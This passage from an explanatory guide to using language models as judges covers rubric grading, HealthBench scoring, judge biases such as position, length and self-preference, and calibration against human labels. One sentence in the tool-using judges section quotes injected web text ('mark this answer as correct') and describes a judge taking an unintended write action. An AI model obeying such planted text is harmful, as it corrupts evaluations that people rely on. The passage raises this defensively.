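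| **By rubric** | A question, one reply and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | Long answers with many requirements |

Single-output grading is the only one of the four that gives the shop a pass rate without further preparation. According to Zheng and colleagues, it may miss subtle differences between two good answers. They also expected its scores to shift more than pairwise results when a team changes the judge model.

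Pairwise comparison detects small differences better, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. If two versions of the chatbot both promise a 60-day return period, the judge may still prefer the more polite one. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 for five versions to 190 for 20. Each pair needs a comparison on every question, usually in both orders because judges tend to favour one position. Comparing each new version only with the current one avoids most of these comparisons.

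A reference answer helps most when the judge might not be able to work out the right answer itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when it was told to reason step by step, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when given them alone, but a wrong answer in the prompt misled it. Current models are much better at maths, but they still need a shop's postage rule in the prompt to check an answer against it. If that rule is out of date, the judge will apply it anyway.

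Grading by rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones, such as the four about helpfulness. A team can ask about all the criteria in one request or send a separate request for each. Separate requests keep the verdict on one criterion from affecting the next, but they multiply the cost. Agnoli and colleagues also graded their 3,474 AI Overviews for medical quality this way, which took 41,180 requests.

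### Scores weighted by token probability

A judge that scores from 1 to 5 gives many replies a 4, which makes them impossible to rank. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed a way round this as part of G-Eval, a method for prompting judge models. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. G-Eval takes the probabilities of the possible scores and computes their weighted average:

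score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*.

If the probabilities for a reply are 0.2 for a score of 3, 0.5 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, the weighted score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. Another reply with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 gets 3.7. The most likely score is 4 for both replies, but their weighted scores differ.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, can hide uncertainty. A reply with equal probabilities of 1 and 5 gets a 3, the same as a reply with all its probability on 3, although a person should probably read the first one. The calculation also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. A probability of 0.3 for a score of 5 doesn't show that 30% of reviewers would give the reply a 5, unless someone has checked the judge's probabilities against reviewers' scores.

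Some companies don't let users see these probabilities, but users can instead run the judge repeatedly and average the scores. With the first set of probabilities, the average of 20 runs would usually be within about 0.3 of 4.1, at 20 times the price of a single run. Repeated runs also suit prompts that ask for an explanation before the score. Once the judge has written that a reply is "accurate but curt", the score is nearly determined, so most of the uncertainty comes from which explanation the judge happens to write.

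The same method works for pass/fail verdicts. The shop can record the probability that the scorer assigns to the word PASS, instead of the word itself, and send replies with a probability near 0.5 to a reviewer.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large-scale example of rubric grading. The model under test writes the next reply in each of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), which includes HealthBench in a larger set of medical tests, a language model generated most of the conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese test, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

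Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli and colleagues quote one that gives 7 points to a reply that "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and another that takes 8 points from a reply that recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks the reply against each criterion separately. The score for a conversation is the total points for the criteria met, including the negative ones, divided by the most points a reply could earn.

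Suppose the missed-dose question has three positive criteria: 7 points for warning against a double dose, 5 for asking when the dose was due and 3 for advising a call to the clinic. A reply that meets the first two gets 12/15, or 80%. A reply that meets the last two but recommends a double dose gets 5 + 3 − 8 = 0. A reply that only recommends a double dose gets −8/15, or −53%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the last step, which is to average the conversation scores with equal weight and limit the result to between 0 and 100%. The limits apply only to the average, so a negative score on one conversation still lowers it.

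A reply can make up for a dangerous mistake by meeting other criteria. With a longer list worth 50 points, a reply could earn 45, lose 8 for the double dose and still score 74%. *ClinConsensus* calls this scoring "compensatory" and instead requires a reply to cover enough of its criteria to pass. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, scores whole conversations and gives the lowest safety score to any conversation in which the assistant commits a critical violation, such as missing the symptoms of an emergency. This rule seems better for deciding whether a product is safe to release, while HealthBench's method makes finer distinctions between models that are all reasonably safe.

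OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 against physicians on 29,511 cases, each a reply paired with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on these cases. Most cases had two verdicts, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for the physicians against one another. A grader that passed replies at random, at the physicians' rate of 77%, would score about 0.50. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately well.

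The check covers only 34 criteria, which the physicians agreed on in advance and which apply to many conversations. In the study of AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and there is no comparable evidence for these. They may be easier to grade, since it is easier to tell whether a reply mentions antibiotics than whether it suits the reader's level of knowledge.

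Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the disagreement. A physician's general strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Test designers can address missing context, although it explained only about 3% of the disagreement. *PatientAgentBench* gives its judges the patient's full profile, including details that the assistant under test has to ask for.

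Agnoli and colleagues applied the rubrics to AI Overviews. The summaries earned 38% of the available points overall, scoring 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness. But the physicians had written the criteria for a chatbot, and some criteria reward asking the user for more information, which a search summary can't easily do.

OpenAI's 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), replaced the mostly generated conversations with ones that physicians had with ChatGPT about clinical work. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. About a third of the examples come from physicians deliberately trying to make the model fail, and the selection favours questions that recent OpenAI models did poorly on. The test has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The best system, GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher than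 human physicians who had unlimited time, web access and the relevant specialty.

That result is about rubric scores. A physician writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows, and a rubric can count each omission as a missed point. A separate comparison in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) avoids this problem by having a panel of physicians judge the answers directly. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those written by physicians. OpenAI ran both studies on its own products. The company says it now uses both versions of HealthBench.

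### Fine-tuned judges

*Fine-tuning* a judge means training an existing language model further on outputs that people have already labeled. The judge learns the standard from those labels, as COMET does, as well as from the prompt, so it can pick up preferences that a team finds hard to put into words. If the shop's reviewers consistently fail replies that sound like legal notices, a fine-tuned judge may learn to fail them too, even if nobody wrote the rule down.

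A fine-tuned judge can also be small enough for a team to run on its own computers. Agnoli and colleagues ran HallOumi on one consumer graphics card, which took a week. A team that runs its own judge controls the version, so a supplier can't change the judge halfway through a comparison.

A fine-tuned judge needs enough consistent labels to train on, plus others to test with. It also lacks the main convenience of a prompt, which is that it's easy to change. If the shop starts paying for postage, a developer can edit one line of the prompt, but a judge that learned the old rule from examples may need new labels and more training. A fine-tuned judge also becomes less reliable as the systems it scores change. It best suits a stable criterion, a large volume of outputs and a team that has already paid for the labels. A prompt is a better choice for a team that is still revising its rubric.

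### Panels of judges

The simplest panel sends the same prompt to several models and averages their scores or takes a majority vote. *PatientAgentBench* averages the scores of several models. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a result from Bedi and colleagues in which a panel's reliability was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The panel did well by comparison, but the clinicians agreed little with each other.

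A panel costs as much as all its members combined, and it adds less information than the number of votes suggests, as Kohli's nine judges showed. It helps most when one model's quirks could skew the scores, for example when one of the systems under test comes from the same company as the judge. If every judge lacks the same fact, adding more judges only increases the agreement on the wrong answer.

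Other panels divide up the work. The survey by You and colleagues describes three arrangements. In a parallel panel, the judges work separately and a rule combines their findings. In Multi-Agent Verification, for example, each judge checks a different aspect of the answer. In a sequential panel, each judge works on the previous judge's output, so one might list the claims in a reply and the next check them. A person can review each step, but a claim missing from the list never gets checked. In a debate, the judges read one another's reasons and may revise their verdicts. This can lead the other judges to accept a correct objection that one judge raised, or lead that judge to drop it.

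### Judges that use tools

Suppose the chatbot writes, "I've refunded your order, and the money will arrive by Friday." A judge that has only the conversation can't tell whether either statement is true. You et al. use the term *agent-as-a-judge* for a system that runs its own checks and uses the results in its verdict, so asking the same model for an overall score five times doesn't qualify.

The survey describes the process as a loop. The judge starts with the reply and its instructions, chooses a check, receives the result, adds it to its notes, and either chooses another check or gives a verdict. For the refund, it might look up the order in the shop's database, find a refund from that morning, and look up how long the payment company takes to process refunds. If that takes five working days and today is Wednesday, the judge fails the reply for saying "Friday".

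Tools can show a judge the state of a system, such as a file or database record, or provide facts that the judge can't reliably supply itself, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. Among the 34 tool-using judges that You et al. examined in detail, code execution and search were the most common tools. Some judges choose a tool by a fixed rule, such as sending every maths answer to a program. Others search only when the evidence they have looks weak, which requires fewer searches but depends on the judge being able to detect when it lacks information.

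So far, agent judges have not outperformed ordinary judges on every benchmark. You et al. compared five agent judges with three ordinary judges specially trained in reasoning. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors despite differences in style, TIR-Judge, a trained agent judge that uses tools, scored highest at 83.7%, and the best ordinary judge scored 73.9%. On JudgeBench, where judges must pick the objectively correct answer from a pair, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary judge 67.7%. Two of the other agent judges scored about 45% on JudgeBench, which is worse than chance.

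The models behind these judges differed in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools. The tests also consist of fixed pairs of answers, many of which a judge can assess from the text alone. A judge would hardly score better on these tests by looking in a database, and You and colleagues call for new tests that measure how well a judge finds evidence.

Each check adds time and cost, and a mistake in an early check can cause errors in later ones. Tools also create security risks. A web page the judge opens may contain text such as "mark this answer as correct", and a judge that can change the order database might issue a refund while checking for one. The shop should give its judge permission to read records but not to change them.

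Often the shop won't need a tool-using judge. If the order record is enough to check any claim about refunds, a developer can write code that fetches the record and puts it in the prompt, and an ordinary judge can compare it with the reply. If the judge would only be checking whether the refund exists, code can do that instead. Letting the judge choose its own checks is worth the expense when nobody can predict what evidence it will need to assess an output, as with a research report that cites forty sources.

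## What systematic errors do judge models make?

Averaging many verdicts from one judge removes random error, or noise, but leaves systematic error, or *bias*. Suppose the shop's judge model passes the wrong reply "You can return items within 30 days, and we pay the postage" in 60% of runs. The majority verdict from 21 runs would then be wrong about 83% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave most of its votes to the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions.

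To detect a bias, researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, and count how often the verdict changes. This test needs no human labels, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right, but it misses cases where the judge gives the same wrong verdict both times.

### Preference for a position

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an answer because of its place in the prompt. The usual test is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If the judge picks the first slot both times, it has chosen a different answer each time.

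Some of these reversals are noise. If a judge prefers one answer with probability *p* regardless of order, its verdicts in the two orders differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured reversal rates of 55.4% across judges from four families of open models and 78.8% for Google's Gemma 2, so order must have influenced those verdicts.

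Which position a judge favours depends on the prompt as well as the judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first position in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. When the article came after them, it picked the second position on 26% and the first on 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured position was the one next to the article. GPT-4o-mini favoured first answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* but strongly favoured second ones in *BayesJudge* (2026).

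The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only when both verdicts agree. This cancels a pure preference for one position, but it doubles the number of judge calls and records a tie whenever the verdicts differ, even if the judge slightly preferred the better answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.1 points on pairs designed to mislead judges.

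Zarei and colleagues tried letting the judge answer "equal" and making it write an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. When judges scored one criterion at a time, the two changes together cut disagreement between the two orders of presenting the summaries by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. However, the judges then answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. The "equal" answers are correct if the summaries were equally good, but no person checked whether they were.

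### Preference for longer answers

In the same study, the longer of two summaries won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had a program count the words in each summary and send it back for rewriting until it was within 10% of a target length. After that, the longer summary was only about one word longer, and it won 57%. Asking the models for a length wasn't enough, since one of them hit the target on its first attempt only 7% of the time.

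Some of the 74% reflects quality rather than bias, because a longer summary can contain more of the important facts. *Judging the Judges* separates the effects of length and content by adding filler to some answers and cutting content from others. Three judges preferred the padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter answer had lost content, every judge preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. The direction of the length bias varies between judges, so a team has to test its own.

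Equalising the lengths of outputs before judging works for comparing summarisers, but not for scoring a live chatbot like the shop's, because customers receive the untrimmed replies. To test whether padding sways the judge, the shop can instead add a polite paragraph with no useful content to 50 replies that its reviewers failed, and count how many the judge now passes.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

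*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers that it wrote itself. A high rate of votes for its own answers doesn't prove unfairness, because those answers may really be better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two cases. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, *r* the rate at which it votes for that answer when it is better, and *u* the rate when it is worse. Then

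bias = (1 − *a*)·*u* − *a*·(1 − *r*).

If *a* = 0.70, *r* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.45, the judge votes for its own output 80% of the time, and most of those votes are correct. The first term, 0.135, is the share of comparisons in which it wrongly votes for its own output, and the second, 0.035, is the share in which it wrongly votes against it. The difference is a bias of 10 percentage points toward its own output.

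Even *u* can exaggerate unfairness. A judge that got a question wrong may also fail to identify the right answer, and would then vote for a wrong one no matter which model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62% and for other models' wrong answers with about 43%, and the unfair part is the 19-point difference. For Llama-3.1-70B on MATH-500, the figures were 28% and 30%, showing no sign of favouritism.

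Only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured remained after this control, across 37,448 comparisons. The larger Qwen models still clearly favoured their own answers on several tests. Most of the judges dated from 2024 or earlier, and on open-ended tasks other models decided which answer was better, so the percentage may not apply to current judges.

Other designs control for less. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from a judge's score for its own answer. This controls for the answer's quality, but not for the judge's difficulty with hard questions. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares the judge with an independent one and uses a regression to control for differences in overall strictness, which can easily be mistaken for favouritism. In *FaithfulBench* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash gave its own answers an average score of 0.119, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave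 the same answers 0.087. But Opus also scored GPT-5.6 Terra's answers 0.013 lower than Gemini did, so Opus's general strictness may explain part of the gap.

A judge may also favour related models. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers from all four, without any judge grading its own output. Each judge supported its own family's answers more than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. The Yi judge's scores alone didn't reveal this bias, because Yi's answers were weaker and it gave the other families' answers similar support (50.1%). Familiarity with the text may partly explain the bias. Judges assigned each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from another family.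 Adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause.

The easiest remedy for self-preference is to hide who wrote each answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no correct answer and found that self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know the source. Labeling an answer "self" raised its score and labeling it "other" lowered it, even when the label was false. A familiar style is still visible when names are hidden, so a team that compares models from several developers should also use judges from more than one.

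Recent judges seem less prone to favour models from their own developer. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with a Gemini judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) also found no sign of this bias.

### Leniency towards confident wrong answers

Judge models can pass a fluent, confident answer that contains a serious error. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were false accepts. Wahi gives examples from code review, scored out of 5. One program would have run out of memory under sustained load. An expert gave it 1 for robustness, but the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional style. Another program contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge approvingly called this error handling "defensive". It had detected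 the error handling but misjudged its effect, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

Wahi tried four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, including stricter definitions and score limits for known faults, but exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Wahi then had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose to 51.9%. The evidence for this remedy is modest, because the gain was five programs out of 54 and a model calibrated on expert scores supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

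Judges with a reference answer or detailed rubric often err towards rejecting good answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers to legal questions with official ones. It accepted 3% of the answers that people considered wrong but rejected 15% of those they considered right, often because a correct answer was not specific enough. In *Legal Research Bench*, the Claude and Gemini judges made more than three false rejects for every false accept, while GPT-5.4 made 1.3. An answer had to meet every item in the rubric to pass, so a judge that wrongly rejected items would fail many good answers. The researchers chose GPT-5.4, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items, and the experts passed 67.7%.

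The same judge can be too generous to one system and too harsh to another. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' scores with DeepSeek V4-Pro's scores for six models' answers to 413 business problems. The experts gave the best model 4.14 out of 5 and the worst 3.04, while the judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72. The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the gap between best and worst by about two thirds. A company using such a judge to compare two versions of its chatbot might pick the right one but greatly overestimate the improvement.

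### Problems the judge cannot solve

A judge often fails to tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one when it can't solve the problem itself. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each question supplied one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style. A second model checked the grading to remove answers marked wrong only because of their format. The final set had 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

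A judge had to favour the correct answer across both orders to score a point. A judge that guessed but stuck to its guess would therefore get 50%, while one that guessed afresh each time would get 25%. These were the original scores of judges that used the same prompt:

| Judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% |
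| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues also asked four of the models to solve the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6%, almost exactly their scores as judges. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, whereas GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it. Claude's overall judging score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% on a second set of pairs built from its own answers. Both answers in each of these pairs were Claude's, so a model can judge its own mistakes poorly without favouring its own answers over another model's.

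These scores are out of date. The best models of 2026 solve much harder problems than o3-mini could, and if judging still improves along with solving, they should get most of these pairs right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges, reports its JudgeBench results as kappa instead of accuracy, so they are hard to compare directly with the older scores. The limit still applies to new problems, because a judge about as capable as the model it grades would often get the same questions wrong.

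### What the judge is shown

Even a judge that can solve every problem can't check a reply against source material it hasn't seen, such as a policy. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much this matters by giving the same judges the same outputs with and without the source material. In one example, an assistant had to find the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

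Three judges scored 1,100 claims that had human labels, with and without the source document. Without it, their *balanced accuracy* was between 0.565 and 0.587. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors a judge catches and the share of correct claims it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. With the document, the range was 0.775 to 0.795. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it was less accurate without the document than the cheapest judge was with it.

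A reference answer can help or harm, depending on how many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on two tasks:

| The judge also sees | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither source nor reference** | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| **Source only** | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| **Reference only** | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| **Source and reference** | 0.618 | 0.903 |

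The judge treated correct sentences as errors when the reference summary didn't mention the same facts. With the article alone, it wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences, and adding the reference raised this to 70%. A person had written each reference, which was only one of many good summaries of its article. On questions with a single answer, the reference is enough to tell whether a response is correct, though part of its advantage there is trivial because a correct response repeats it. The summary result comes from one judge and one dataset, but *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same fault in judges that see only a reference, which give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits.

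Adding context can make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different question, it wrongly flagged 20.9 passages per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the right one. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points. Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full source but raised slightly more false alarms. For the returns chatbot, giving the judge the current returns policy matters much more than giving it the whole staff handbook or a model reply.

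### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Two prompts that ask for the same judgement can produce different pass rates. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested judges with three prompts for detecting invented facts and compared their labels with reference labels. The *net error* is the difference between the number of false alarms and the number of misses, as a share of all answers, and it measures how far off the judge's overall rate is. When Gemma-2-9B judged one model's answers, changing the prompt moved its net error from 9 points in one direction to 15 in the other. Claude Opus 4.7's net error moved by 2 to 9 points, depending on which model's answers it was judging. If the shop edits its judge prompt between evaluating two versions of the chatbot, a shift of that size could hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one.

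Offering a judge model an option it rarely uses can still change its verdicts. When Zarei and colleagues let DeepSeek-V3.1 answer "equal", it did so on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, but its disagreement between orders rose from 53% to 70%.

A team that changes a judge's prompt should score the same outputs with the old and new versions. It can also try several wordings on outputs with human labels, choose the one with the smallest net error, and report how much the others differed. Telling the judge how to support its verdict can also help. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In a separate comparison with a higher starting level, stating exactly what counted as an error reduced false alarms by 3.59 on average.

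### Which errors have shrunk?

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared two judge models from 2024 with five from 2026. Position bias had almost disappeared in the newer models, and none of them favoured answers described as popular. All five still had a length bias, and an answer's emotional tone or appeals to authority could change their verdicts.

Position bias hasn't declined in every judge. *Reliability without Validity* still found a noticeable bias in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, and in *BayesJudge* the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one pair. Teams tend to choose small models for scoring thousands of outputs, so checking both orders is still worthwhile. Self-preference also looks small in the 2026 judges, but few studies have tested them with controls as strict as those of Roytburg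 and colleagues. Missing context remains a problem however capable the judge is.

Different judges also share many of the remaining weaknesses. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, some changes of emotional tone flipped almost every judge's verdict, while others affected almost none. Pooling the judges' scores doesn't correct errors they share. On 82 of 84 high-confidence mistakes by the decision model Jev, the median score of Rao and Callison-Burch's three judge models was the same wrong answer.

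## How is a scorer checked against human judgement?

Comparing one judge model with another can't reveal the errors that both make, so a team has to compare its scorer with people. For this it needs a *calibration set*, a collection of outputs labelled by both people and the scorer. The shop could build one in a few days from several hundred of its chatbot's replies. But a poor scorer can look good depending on which replies the shop includes and what it shows the reviewers.

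### Building the calibration set

A team should draw most of the replies at random, because the scorer will have to grade ordinary replies in use. The team can also draw at random within groups. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, sampled 320 responses this way to cover its different models, subjects and types of challenge.

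A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 5% of the chatbot's replies are bad, 200 random replies include about 10 bad ones, and a scorer that catches 7 of those could have a true specificity from about 40% to 90%. The shop can add more bad replies from another source, such as customer complaints, though customers probably notice blatant errors more often than subtle ones. It shouldn't look for them among the replies that the scorer failed, because the scorer caught all of those and its specificity would look too high. The shop also has to mark the added replies so that it can leave them out when it estimates the pass rate.

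Reviewers should label the replies without seeing the scorer's verdicts. In *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of models that detect anomalies, five experts instead saw a judge's score and explanation for each of 370 answers and marked only whether they agreed, which they did 93.8% of the time. The researchers chose this method to spare the experts fatigue, but it probably raised the agreement rate, because a judge's explanation can be persuasive. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of them had presumably voted wrongly at first, but an agreement rate collected after people see the judge's explanation partly measures how convincing the judge is.

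The shop also needs a rule for settling disputes between reviewers, set before anyone compares their labels with the scorer's. The rule could be a majority vote of three reviewers or the decision of a named expert. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented facts in AI-written code, the researchers labelled 138 responses blind, then re-examined every response on which they and the judge disagreed. The final agreement was 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. The second look surely corrected some human errors. But because it covered only disagreements, it could raise the agreement but not lower it, and any mistake that the researchers and the judge had both made stayed in the data. Re-examining an equal number of agreements as well would have been fairer.

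Finally, the shop splits the labelled replies in two. It revises the judge's prompt until the verdicts match the labels well on one part, then runs the finished prompt once on the other and reports that result. The result on the first part would be partly luck, because the shop chose the prompt for how well it matched those labels. Replies to the same question should stay in the same part, or the test part will contain near-copies of replies the shop has already used to tune the prompt.

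### From a confusion matrix to balanced accuracy

Suppose the test part has 200 replies. A *confusion matrix* counts each combination of human label and scorer's verdict:

| | Scorer passes | Scorer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers pass** | 160 | 10 |
| **Reviewers fail** | 12 | 18 |

The reviewers passed 170 replies and the scorer passed 160 of those, so its sensitivity is 160/170 = 94%. The reviewers failed 30 and the scorer failed 18 of those, so its specificity is 18/30 = 60%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

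Raw agreement is (160 + 18)/200 = 89%, much higher than 77%. The estimated pass rate is 172/200 = 86%, close to the true 85%, because the 12 false accepts nearly cancel the 10 false rejects. The scorer is therefore adequate for a manager who uses only the pass rate. But if the shop used it to block bad replies before customers saw them, 40% of the bad ones would get through.

### Why raw agreement flatters a scorer that passes everything

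A program that passes every reply without reading it would agree with the reviewers on all 170 good replies, so its raw agreement would be 85%, only four points below the real scorer's. If the chatbot improved until 95% of its replies were good, the program's raw agreement would rise to 95%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity (100%) and specificity (0%), would be 50% in both cases.

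When errors are rare, a judge can match almost all the human labels and still miss every error. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge decided whether responses contained a faithful description, and it matched the researchers' labels on 102 of 105. It had labelled every response faithful and missed all three inaccurate ones, so its kappa was zero. Three inaccurate responses are too few to conclude that the judge is poor or to support a claim that it is 97% accurate. A judge that catches half of such errors would still miss all three one time in eight.

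*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger test, in which model-based checkers looked for faulty items in BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs where one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. The checkers agreed with a majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five other people. But a panel of models caught only about 11% of the faulty pairs, which made up 5.5% of the collection. Six of the seven checkers were worse than a single person at finding faulty pairs.

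Collot and colleagues give an example in which raw agreement favours a different judge from balanced accuracy. Two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations caught, of 83** | 63 | 47 |
| **Acceptable responses passed, of 917** | 784 | 848 |
| **Raw agreement** | 85% | 90% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 81% | 75% |
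| **Violation rate reported (true rate 8.3%)** | 19.6% | 11.6% |

They prefer Judge A, and the reason follows from the formula for the share of outputs that a scorer passes, p̂ = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀). If two systems have different true pass rates θ, the difference that the scorer reports is

difference in p̂ = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × difference in θ.

The factor in brackets is *Youden's J*, a measure from medical testing. A scorer with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.6, so it shrinks a true gap of 40 points between two chatbots to 24. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks scorers in the same order as J. Neither measure depends on how common good outputs are in the calibration set.

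Judge B's reported violation rate is much closer to the truth than Judge A's, so a team that publishes an uncorrected rate would do better with B. Judge A has little advantage even for comparing systems. Its J is 25% larger than B's, but because it flags more responses, the random variation in its reported rate is also about 24% larger. Near this violation rate, a team would need almost the same number of outputs with either judge to detect a given difference. Balanced accuracy can expose a scorer that passes everything, but a team choosing between two reasonable scorers should look at sensitivity and specificity separately and consider which error would do it more harm.

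Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. When they chose by balanced accuracy, they got the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% when they chose by raw agreement. They drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many simulated judges were worse than guessing. Real judges are usually more alike, so the benefit may be different for them.

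### Agreement on single outputs and on rankings

A team may care less about individual verdicts than about which of several systems is best. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper about search evaluation, distinguishes two checks: whether the judge's labels match people's labels on single items, and whether they put the systems in the same order as people's labels do. A judge that matches people poorly on single items can still rank the systems much as they do.

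Suppose customers prefer the new chatbot's reply to the old one's in 65% of pairs, and a judge sides with the customer 65% of the time, whichever version the customer prefers. The judge then prefers the new version in

0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5%

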